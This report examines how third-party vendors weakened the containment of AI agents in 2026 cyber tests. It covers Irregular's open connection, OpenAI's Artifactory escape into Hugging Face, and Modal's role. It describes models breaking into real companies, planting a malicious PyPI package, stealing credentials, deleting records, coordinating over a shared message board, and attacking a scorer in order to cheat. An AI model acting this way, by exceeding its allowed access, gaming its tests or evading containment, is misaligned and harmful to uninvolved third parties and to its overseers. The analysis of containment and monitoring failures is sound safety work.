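# Third-party infrastructure vendors as a weak point in containing AI agents

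## What labs buy from vendors, and where containment can fail

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, buy much of what they need to train and test those models from outside vendors. They rent computers, run the model's code in isolated environments that other companies operate, hire outside firms to design tests, and use third-party software throughout. Labs and vendors together control the settings that determine what a model can reach. In 2026 one such setting was wrong, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got onto the internet during security tests with the same vendor, Irregular, and compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

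### Agents, sandboxes and reduced safeguards

The models in those tests were working as agents. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to read. The agent runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command, often with no human involvement in between. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes such a system as a language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. It lists privileges, meaning permissions to interact with tools, users and other systems, among an agent's key attributes. Containment means keeping an agent's actions inside the systems its operators intended it to reach.

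The usual means of containment is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. The model itself normally runs elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes a testing program called Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sorts isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation stops code from breaking out onto the machine running the sandbox. Network isolation governs which other computers the code can contact, and a sandbox can lack it even when host isolation is excellent. Network isolation depends largely on outbound access, a machine's ability to open connections to other networks, including the internet.

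Containment matters most in cyber security tests, because labs remove other protections for them. Before release, a lab needs to know how good a model is at breaking into computers. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden string. Released models come with filters and monitoring that block this sort of work. Labs test without them, under what are called reduced safeguards, because the results would otherwise partly measure the filters. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that it does this to estimate a model's maximal capabilities, and Anthropic calls the practice standard for cyber tests.

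Testers vary in how many safeguards they remove. In the tests that went wrong at Irregular, the models kept their built-in safety training, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK institute disables some filters and gives agents open internet access because it wants to learn whether criminals could misuse a model for real attacks, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In every case, safety depends more on the test environment. Anthropic writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate issued guidance for this kind of testing, *Securing AI testing environments*, which cautions organisations against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

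### Four kinds of vendor

Compute clouds rent out machines. On a typical one, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the customer's choice of service determines how much of the setup the customer must do. With AWS's basic virtual machines, the customer does all of the necessary security configuration. With its more managed storage and database services, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform.

Hosted sandboxes sit a layer higher. A company such as Modal lets a customer request an isolated environment with a few lines of code. Modal separates that environment from its own machines and from other customers' work with either a protective software layer between the code and the operating system or a full virtual machine. The customer chooses the network policy.

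Evaluation vendors build or run tests of a lab's models, often before release. Irregular, the most important example here, writes scenarios based on real attack patterns, simulates whole company networks and gives the model an objective inside them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations or more across several models, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three reasons to hire such firms: outsiders can confirm a lab's own results, test the same claims by different methods, and bring expertise that the lab lacks. Anthropic says its outside evaluators offer more diverse environments than it could build alone.

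Software tools are the least visible purchase. JFrog, a software company, makes Artifactory, which supplies software packages to machines that should not contact public package sites directly. OpenAI ran its own copy inside its research environment. Inspect also belongs in this category, although it is free. AISI has helped METR and Apollo Research, two independent evaluators, adopt its sandboxing tools.

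### One test run, from prompt to result

Take a capture-the-flag exercise that an evaluation vendor has built for a lab. Arrangements differ, and what follows combines features of several real ones.

The lab writes the prompt, but someone else controls the network, so the prompt can be wrong about internet access. In the tests at Irregular, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that its environment was a simulation with no internet access, but that statement had no effect on the network.

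The vendor builds the scenario and the network. For one exercise, Irregular's engineers invented a company, and the model's instructions included the company's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. The vendor also decides whether the machines have outbound access, and the right choice varies by test. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is at times critical because real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it is less realistic. A technician therefore cannot tell from the network settings alone whether an open connection is an error or a design choice.

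A cloud provider supplies the machines and applies whatever firewall rules its customer entered. It has no particular reason to know that the customer meant to isolate the machines.

Once the run starts, a control program passes the prompt to the model, the model replies with a command, the command runs in the sandbox, and the output goes back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the manual for a testing platform called Hawk, shows how finely a careful operator can divide control at this stage. Hawk treats the control program as trusted and gives it open internet access. It treats the sandbox as untrusted, keeps the keys to the model out of it, and blocks its internet access by default. At the "standard" level, the definition of an individual task can open the network, while at the "strict" level, only the person who configures the whole set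 of tests can do so, and Hawk refuses any task whose own definition requests internet access.

An agent may need to install software during a task, so labs deliberately let sandboxed agents reach a tool that downloads packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages. The lab that hosts such a tool decides which requests to permit, but it relies on the vendor's code to enforce that decision.

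The test ends when the agent submits the flag or runs out of attempts, and the control program records a score. The lab and the vendor can both read the agent's transcript and the network logs afterward. Automatic screening of these records is of limited help because the assigned task is itself hacking, and Irregular reports that existing monitoring products flag most of what a model legitimately does in these exercises.

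### Misconfiguration and vulnerability

Two different faults can let an agent out of such a test. Suppose a lab wants a sandbox that can contact only one other machine, a package server.

In one version of the story, an engineer copies the settings from an earlier test that needed the internet and forgets to close the outbound rule. When the agent requests a web page, the page loads. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system more open than its operators intended even though the software works as designed. Anyone who had tried to load a web page from inside the sandbox beforehand would have noticed the problem and could have fixed it by changing one rule.

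In the other version, the engineer closes the rule correctly and web pages do not load, so the web-page check would have found no problem. But the package server has a programming error that lets a request of a certain form make it fetch any address on the internet and return the contents. The agent finds and uses the error. This is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit even when the operators have set the software up as intended. Quite possibly nobody at the lab or the vendor knew about it, and the lasting fix has to come from the company that wrote the server.

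Both kinds of fault occurred in 2026. Anthropic says its own models reached the internet through "an open path", while OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory before they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Pre-run validation, or checking before a test starts that the environment is closed where it should be, takes little effort and works well against misconfiguration, but it is weak against unknown flaws. The two kinds of fault are not fully separate, however. In the invented example, the programming error leads to the internet only because somebody gave the package server an internet connection. The same error would have been far less useful to the agent if the server had held a fixed stock of packages and had no connection.

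### Who answers for which setting

Cloud companies settled a version of this problem years ago by dividing security duties between supplier and customer, an arrangement called shared responsibility. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical computer into many virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which for a basic virtual machine covers the machine's operating system and applications, and the settings of the firewall that AWS provides. Some duties fall on both. For example, AWS patches its own infrastructure and the customer patches its own systems.

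This division clearly makes the customer responsible for outbound access, but it doesn't ensure that the customer handles security well. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent set up a base on Modal's platform because a Modal customer had left a publicly reachable service unsecured. Modal had met its own responsibilities, and Fortune (2026) reported that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way".

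Using an evaluation vendor further divides responsibility for containment. If the vendor rents the machines, it is the cloud's customer, so the AWS model makes it responsible for the firewall. That model doesn't cover the lab. The agreement between the lab and the vendor determines whether the lab must check the vendor's network or the vendor must ask what the lab has told the agent in its prompt. The lab might not check because it assumes the security specialist it hired has closed the network. The vendor runs some tests with internet access and some without, so it might assume the lab knows which kind it ordered. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew the connection was open. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which suggests that the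 earlier process left room for doubt.

According to METR's manual, Hawk's network guarantees apply to its default type of sandbox. For sandboxes hosted on Amazon's machines, on Modal or elsewhere, isolation depends on how the provider and the user have configured it, and METR tells users to "verify isolation against the provider before relying on it".

### Getting in and getting out

Vendors need different defences against intruders, who may steal a model or a customer's data, and against agents that may escape and act on systems belonging to someone else. Passwords, encryption and closed incoming connections protect against intruders. Containing an agent requires limits on outgoing connections and people who monitor those connections. A break-in hurts the lab, the vendor or their customers, who have contracts with one another, while an escape can hurt people who have never heard of the test.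 Anthropic ran its cyber tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not protect the outside organisations its models attacked.

Most vendor security was designed to keep intruders out, and product defaults reflect this. Modal's *Networking and security* describes its sandboxes as "secure-by-default", meaning that they accept no incoming connections and cannot access the customer's other resources on the platform. By default, however, they can connect to any public internet address. Customers can block all outgoing traffic or restrict it to listed addresses or domain names, but they must set this up themselves. E2B, another sandbox provider, also leaves outbound internet access on until the customer turns it off. This default is reasonable for ordinary software, since most programs need to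 download packages and call other services, but for an agent instructed to hack something, outbound access should be off by default.

That choice isn't technically necessary. Docker's *Default security posture* describes sandboxes for a user's own computer that block outgoing traffic unless a rule allows the destination, and Hawk's default is closed too. But differing defaults create their own risk, because a team that moved a test from a closed-by-default product to Modal and set no network policy would open the test to the internet without anyone deciding to.

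Labs' expectations of evaluators have a similar emphasis. Under its principle of "security readiness", the Frontier Model Forum asks outside assessors for strict data handling, confidentiality agreements and access controls that protect sensitive information. The principle does not cover keeping an agent inside the test, although the Forum lists secure testing environments for dangerous capabilities among the things the field still has to develop. Irregular claims more broadly that most systems protect an organisation from threats to itself, and that the tools for protecting third parties from a capable agent on the inside are limited. Irregular has an obvious interest in describing its own lapse as a gap in everyone's tools, but the claim seems fair for tests that need some internet access, where someone must tell permitted traffic from harmful traffic while the agent works. It is much weaker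 for tests that need no access, since customers of at least one vendor, Modal, can block all outgoing traffic with a single parameter.

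## One evaluation vendor's open internet connection

The tests that went wrong at Irregular did not need internet access. In an August 4 statement, OpenAI (2026) describes them as capture-the-flag exercises "intended to be isolated from the internet". According to their prompts, the models had no connection, but the test machines did have one. Between January and early July 2026, models from four labs used it to break into outsiders' systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta acknowledged this within a week of one another, and Google followed in September.

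### The scenario and the prompts

In one scenario Irregular has described, its engineers tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access sensitive data in a live production database. The model had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Exercises like this are long, and according to Anthropic's September assessment of its incidents, the runs in which its models attacked real organisations each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

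Irregular's engineers invented the target company. They normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The coincidence would have been harmless on a closed network, because no model could have reached the real site.

Irregular points out that the prompts gave the target's internal addresses and never sent a model to the real domain. Anthropic writes that none of its prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where its model, Claude, could search for the flag. Both can be true, since giving a model an address does not forbid it to look elsewhere. In at least five of Anthropic's seven runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked elsewhere.

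An incident at AISI in late July gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but models from OpenAI and another lab still took unsanctioned actions on outside services. The comparison is imperfect because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them how they could use it.

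### What Anthropic's models did

The coincidence of names led to the largest group of runs, four from one exercise. In these, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the fictional company, found the real one online and broke into it. The model extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, and added in its September assessment that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

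In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. The simulation included a made-up company's setup instructions for new employees, which listed a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The model published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. In the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One of them was a security company's malware scanner. The model took credentials from the scanner and used them to enter more of that company's infrastructure.

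An internal research model, also unable to reach its target, scanned about 9,000 hosts on the internet and compromised one company's application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped once it concluded that the application was real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found this incident later and has studied it less.

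None of this took much skill. Anthropic describes weak passwords and services that required no login, and says its models found no complex vulnerabilities in the July incidents. It now attributes the models' persistence partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

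OpenAI's case closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. The fictional target's name matched a real domain. An OpenAI model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. As of August 4, Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, and its audit was still under way. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation for much of this, so the two companies' accounts do not independently confirm each other.

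Meta's case came out through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta also confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN, Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. Cyber Daily quotes another part of the statement, which says the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" much as other companies' models had. Meta also said, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, that the test took place in early July, before the model's release, and that the model altered the database behind a website. The company's security staff went through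 over 10,000 records of what the model had done.

In its statement, Meta attributed the fault to its vendor, but US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on August 7 with questions about the adequacy of Meta's own containment, its anomaly detection and its process for authorising reduced safeguards.

In May, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives the fullest description, drawing on the Wall Street Journal. In one run the model tried passwords until one worked. In two others it found login details in public code repositories. Google says the model stopped each time and caused no damage, and that it made sure the three companies knew.

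Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Google did not tell the public about the episode until the Journal approached it. Google's reason was that the episode was a case of "mistaken identity" and so not an example of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That may describe the model fairly, but a company that discloses only misalignment will not report cases in which a vendor's network was open and the model behaved tolerably well. The vendor's other customers need to hear about those cases too.

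### The counts and how they changed

In July Anthropic reported three incidents, covering six runs, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. To publish quickly, it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found the January incident among them.

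It then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cyber security. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The total is now four incidents, involving seven runs and four different models. This search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it relied on Claude to judge the flagged transcripts and does not rule out milder incidents.

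Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a comparable figure for its own work, with incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither figure is limited to runs on machines with an open connection. A lab assessing the risk of an open connection would need the rate among those runs, which could be considerably higher.

### From fault to notice

The dates below come from the companies and from press accounts of what they said. OpenAI's statement gives no date for its model's run.

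| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Anthropic |
| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reported in July | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' websites | Xinhua |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 changes a website's database | EconoTimes |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face incident | Anthropic |
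| July 23 | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cyber tests | Anthropic |
| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account | Anthropic |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account | OpenAI |
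| August 5 | Meta confirms its incident | Blunt Rochester |
| August | Anthropic finds the transcripts that its first search missed | Anthropic |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incident | Xinhua |

The labs' own dates rule out the claim in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) that all the incidents happened in May. If Irregular is right that a single issue was behind every case, the issue dated back to at least January and was still present in early July.

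Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour after OpenAI's models had escaped from a different environment by a different route. It found three incidents within a day. No one had discovered them by watching the tests. The evidence had been in the transcripts since the runs took place, in one case for about three months, but nobody had checked them for this behaviour.

The affected organisations did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic reached two of the three in July, and neither had detected the activity. A lab therefore cannot assume that its tests are contained because nobody outside has reported a problem. The organisations had weak passwords and exposed services or, in the case of one security firm, a scanner that apparently trusted what it downloaded. Organisations that are easy to break into are often also poor at noticing intrusions. Anthropic itself did not find the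 January intrusion until August, so whoever owned those systems probably went at least six months without a warning that would have let them change their credentials.

Once Anthropic knew, the other companies found out fairly quickly. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and it says it told all the relevant developers in late July. Public disclosure took longer, with Anthropic's and Google's accounts appearing seven weeks apart.

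### Three explanations for one open connection

Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration. OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration. Meta's spokesperson attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular by name.

In its August report, Irregular applies the phrase "human oversight" to the company name that turned out to be real. It is vaguer about the connection itself, writing that internet access "was unintentionally made available". Irregular also writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario and that every disclosure after July 30 concerned the same underlying issue.

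The claim that the open connection affected a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Each of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July involved a different fictional scenario, so the connection must have affected at least three. Irregular's report concentrates on the incident involving the mistaken name, and a single scenario makes sense for that one. The malicious package and the scan of 9,000 hosts were unrelated to the name, so a better check on invented names would have prevented the attacks on one company but not the other two incidents.

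In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the clearest explanation so far at a Bloomberg event in London. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes, which cited Bloomberg's report. He also cited time pressure, which is believable given Irregular's short turnaround for a set of tests.

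A misunderstanding and a missed configuration step need somewhat different fixes. If Irregular's staff left the connection open because they thought Anthropic wanted it, or because nobody had told them what the prompt would say, the two companies needed a written specification that both had read. If the staff knew the network should be closed but skipped a step because they were rushed, a specification would have changed little, and they needed a check that blocked the run until the network was closed. Both explanations could be true, since people in a hurry are also less likely to ask what a customer expects. Pre-run validation would have exposed the fault in either case. Anthropic lists it among the measures that could have prevented the incidents and accepts that both companies could have taken such measures.

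### Irregular's defence and its critics

Irregular argues that the incidents were very hard to spot because they occurred in a tiny fraction of simulations, usually hundreds of turns in, and in logs already full of authorised attacks. It adds that the real domain lacked several common protections, so most leading models would have found it easy to exploit. Irregular also says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached or data leaked.

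Picking out one unauthorised attack among thousands of authorised ones is difficult, but finding the open connection required no judgment about what a model was doing. The attacks were rare, whereas the connection was there in every run on the affected machines, whether or not a model used it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that making sure models cannot reach the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures".

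The labs understood these tests not to need internet access, which also weakens Irregular's point that some tests need it to be realistic. Irregular's own response suggests that much of its work can continue without a connection. By August 7, it had entirely cut off internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new process for containing them, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Semafor.

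Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, another firm that tests models before release, was more sympathetic. He told Semafor that an evaluator could follow every best practice and still suspect that new ones were needed. That is probably true when models can find unknown flaws in a closed environment, but it does little to explain an incident in which the environment was open. Irregular itself writes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind.

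Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the report was not what he thinks of as a technical report and that it contained "a lot of marketing spin". The Record complained that Irregular gave no total count of incidents and instead used expressions such as "a handful" and "vast majority". The company did not answer the outlet's questions about the findings.

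A vendor can publish a total, the dates on which the connection was open, and the number of scenarios that ran with it open, even if it has good reasons to withhold other details. Irregular had such reasons, since it works with the labs' unreleased models, its customers were making their own disclosures, and the organisations that the models attacked may not want to be identified. Irregular wrote that it had timed its August report to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google did not comment until September 18. Constantin reports that Irregular then confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue. Readers in August had no way to know that a fourth lab was involved.

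### One vendor, several labs

Labs have good reasons to use the same evaluation vendor. Few people can build a convincing simulated company network and judge a model's attempts to break into it, and outsiders can compare results across labs that use the same test. Irregular sells such tests. Its *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes running Meta's model through two of the company's proprietary suites, one of which consists of multi-stage attack scenarios. The August report places the fault in a set of multi-stage scenarios but does not name the set.

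When a vendor reuses a scenario, it also repeats the scenario's mistakes. Irregular chose one fictional name, and models from several of its customers targeted the same real domain. The labs were separate companies with separate safety teams, but that made no difference to the domain's owner.

Reuse also makes it more likely that a rare incident will happen at least once. Suppose a lab's tests take 5,000 simulations on machines with an open connection, and a model attacks something real in one run out of 10,000. The chance of at least one incident is then about 39 percent. If four labs order the same tests, the total rises to 20,000 simulations and the chance to about 86 percent, with two incidents expected. These figures are only indicative, because the calculation treats runs as independent and uses the upper limit of Irregular's overall rate. But they show how a fault that one lab could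 easily have missed in its own results might still produce several incidents across the vendor's customers.

Splitting the work among vendors would not automatically reduce the harm. If four labs each hired a different firm, and each firm was as likely as Irregular to leave a connection open, the same number of labs would be exposed on average. With a shared vendor, exposures would be less frequent but would affect all four labs at once. Testing for all four would also stop whenever the vendor paused to make repairs. OpenAI says that Irregular paused the evaluations in question, and a longer pause could delay safety testing at several labs just before they release new models.

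Sharing a vendor had a clear advantage in this case, because Anthropic's discovery reached OpenAI through Irregular within days and a repair to the common environment protected every customer. If the four customers had used separate vendors with similar faults, each fault would have had to be discovered separately. Any of the four could also have tested the network from inside, but the fault lasted until Anthropic read its transcripts, so either nobody tried or nobody acted on the result. Each lab may have assumed that one of the others had already checked a specialist firm with such prominent clients.

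Irregular is small for the position it holds. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026) that the company has 50 employees, that it lost no clients over the incidents and that its relationships with them have grown stronger. The labs may have stayed because they were satisfied with Irregular's repairs, or because they have few alternatives. Either way, the threat of losing business is a weak safeguard if a failure affected four major customers and none of them left.

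### How far the companies' own accounts can be trusted

Almost everything known about this case comes from the companies involved, which chose what to look for and what to publish. Google's seven weeks of silence support Gilead's argument that, without binding rules, the labs themselves decide when to report dangerous failures and by what criteria (Gilead, 2026, *The AI Escaped from an Israeli Company's Laboratory. Who Is to Blame?*, a Hebrew commentary).

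The central facts are still fairly reliable. No company gains by admitting that its model broke into a stranger's systems, and the labs and Irregular all agree that the connection was open when it should have been closed, even though they have reason to blame one another. One well-documented case is enough to show that a vendor's error can last for months, go unnoticed by the lab, the vendor and the victims, and lead to real intrusions.

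This case does not establish how common such errors are. Anthropic found this one by searching the records of its own cyber tests, and similar faults would remain undetected at vendors whose customers have not done the same. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is the best evidence against a wider problem, but it covers only one lab. The case is also no basis for ranking Irregular against other evaluators, because a vendor that keeps poor logs or has customers who do not check will look safer than one whose failures are found.

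The companies' explanations deserve less confidence than their descriptions of events, as Anthropic's revisions show. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts, it concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, call the September statement "more candid than most" but object to its language of intent, which they think could mislead or alarm readers.

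The September version is more damaging to Anthropic than the July one, which is a reason to believe it. It also shifts some of the blame from the vendor's network to Anthropic's model, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether it divides the blame correctly. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. An investigator with the same access to Irregular could settle simpler questions that remain open: when the connection was first left on, which scenarios ran with it, and who was responsible for checking it.

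## Failures in bought-in software, hosting and in-house test environments

In the Irregular case, a vendor's error let agents out, but labs might make the same error in environments they run themselves. In the largest of the other 2026 incidents, agents escaped from OpenAI's own research environment through a vendor's software and broke into Hugging Face. In another, AISI gave agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic found faulty settings in its own sandboxes.

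### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation task in its own container, an isolated workspace with its own files and tools. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of these containers shared one login to Artifactory, the internet-connected package server that OpenAI hosted itself. The server therefore linked containers that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and connected them to the internet.

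Agents learned to contact one another before they learned to reach the internet. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive links that it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the material, but failed and left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and they came to use the server as a message board. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because the shared login let them write files.

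Between late May and mid-July, agents also exploited flaws in Artifactory, several of them previously unknown, to send requests to the internet through the server and take administrator control of it. They first reached the internet this way on May 26.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this as it happened. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged an agent scanning the research network. According to the technical report, responders linked the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which models must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag, and found that agents in the test were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

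By late on July 4, the agents were sending Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working. Responders investigated on July 5 and found signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route to administrator access. OpenAI reported that flaw to JFrog on July 6 and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents again reached the public internet through Artifactory.

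OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July 5 response. Yet by OpenAI's own account, its responders had traced the June 27 alert to a test that was using the board. What the two teams had seen in May and June apparently never reached the people who decided to restart the tests. They treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it and left it connected to the internet. Had they known that agents had been getting online through the server since May, they would have had a strong reason to disconnect it first.

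Outsiders have examined the missed warnings in May and June less closely than the attack itself. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, for an independent analysis, but only of events between July 7 and July 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The published account of the missed warnings is therefore OpenAI's own.

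### The intrusion and who noticed it

Agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Over the next two days they ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

The shared server made the attack much larger than one agent could have managed. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins and posted them for the rest. By then the agents could produce a flag for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, in case it rejected flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

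Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says that an AI system for sorting security alerts connected several signals of the attack. Hugging Face closed the entry points and replaced the stolen credentials before it knew whose model was responsible. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the response had been slow over the weekend of the attack. The organisations that Anthropic contacted in July after the tests at Irregular had noticed nothing, so Hugging Face was still far better prepared than they were.

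OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by Artifactory accounts. Agents in other test runs had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

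In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion days earlier. A week after the disclosure, OpenAI added that agents in the incident had used four accounts on four other services. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, researchers have since said that OpenAI's agents used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

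### How far JFrog was at fault

The flaws were in JFrog's code, and JFrog did not know about them. JFrog says in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it released a fix for all customers, protected its cloud customers itself and told self-hosting customers to upgrade. It argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and says OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event".

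JFrog does not date that event. If it means the July 5 incident, agents were online again by July 8 through a different flaw. If it means the July 19 alert, the agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Fast repair helps only with flaws that somebody has reported, and here the agents found them first.

As JFrog says, self-hosted copies of its software take more effort to patch than its cloud service. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), updated in September, warns of an Artifactory flaw that attackers were reportedly exploiting. Organisations that host their own copies, as OpenAI did, have to install fixes for such flaws themselves.

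OpenAI's environment would have had serious gaps even if JFrog's software had been flawless. Agents built the message board with permissions that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI also provided a web gateway for runs that needed to browse. On May 26, agents used it to write to Hugging Face with exposed logins and to set up a relay there for further requests. On July 19, agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a Linux flaw that was already public.

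However, the route to Hugging Face in July depended on Artifactory, a package server. On July 9, an agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

OpenAI deserves most of the blame. It knew that the server had an internet connection and that agents in many runs could write to it, though it could hardly have known about the flaws in advance. The arrangement was also convenient rather than essential, since OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment and accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls.

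### Modal and its customer

Agents used a Modal customer's unsecured application as a base during the attack. The customer was running CyberGym, a security test related to ExploitGym. An OpenAI agent found the application on July 9 while looking for answers.

Modal says the application accepted code from anyone on the internet without a login and ran it in a Modal sandbox. Customers can set up a sandbox this way, but Modal says it is never the default. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's technology chief also said that the customer's code "had a vulnerability that was exploited". OpenAI's report matches Modal's account on both points. Fortune reported that Hugging Face corrected its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal.

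Modal benefits from this version, and OpenAI relies partly on Modal's word. But OpenAI could check Modal's account against its own agents' records, and OpenAI's detailed timeline never shows an agent outside the customer's container on Modal's platform.

Modal's default of open outbound access may still have made the consequences worse. Modal recommends restricting access to what an application needs, but this customer apparently left the default in place. From July 9 until at least July 12, agents used the container to call outside services, forward requests and join Hugging Face's private network. In its statement, Modal responds to Hugging Face's findings and mentions no alert of its own.

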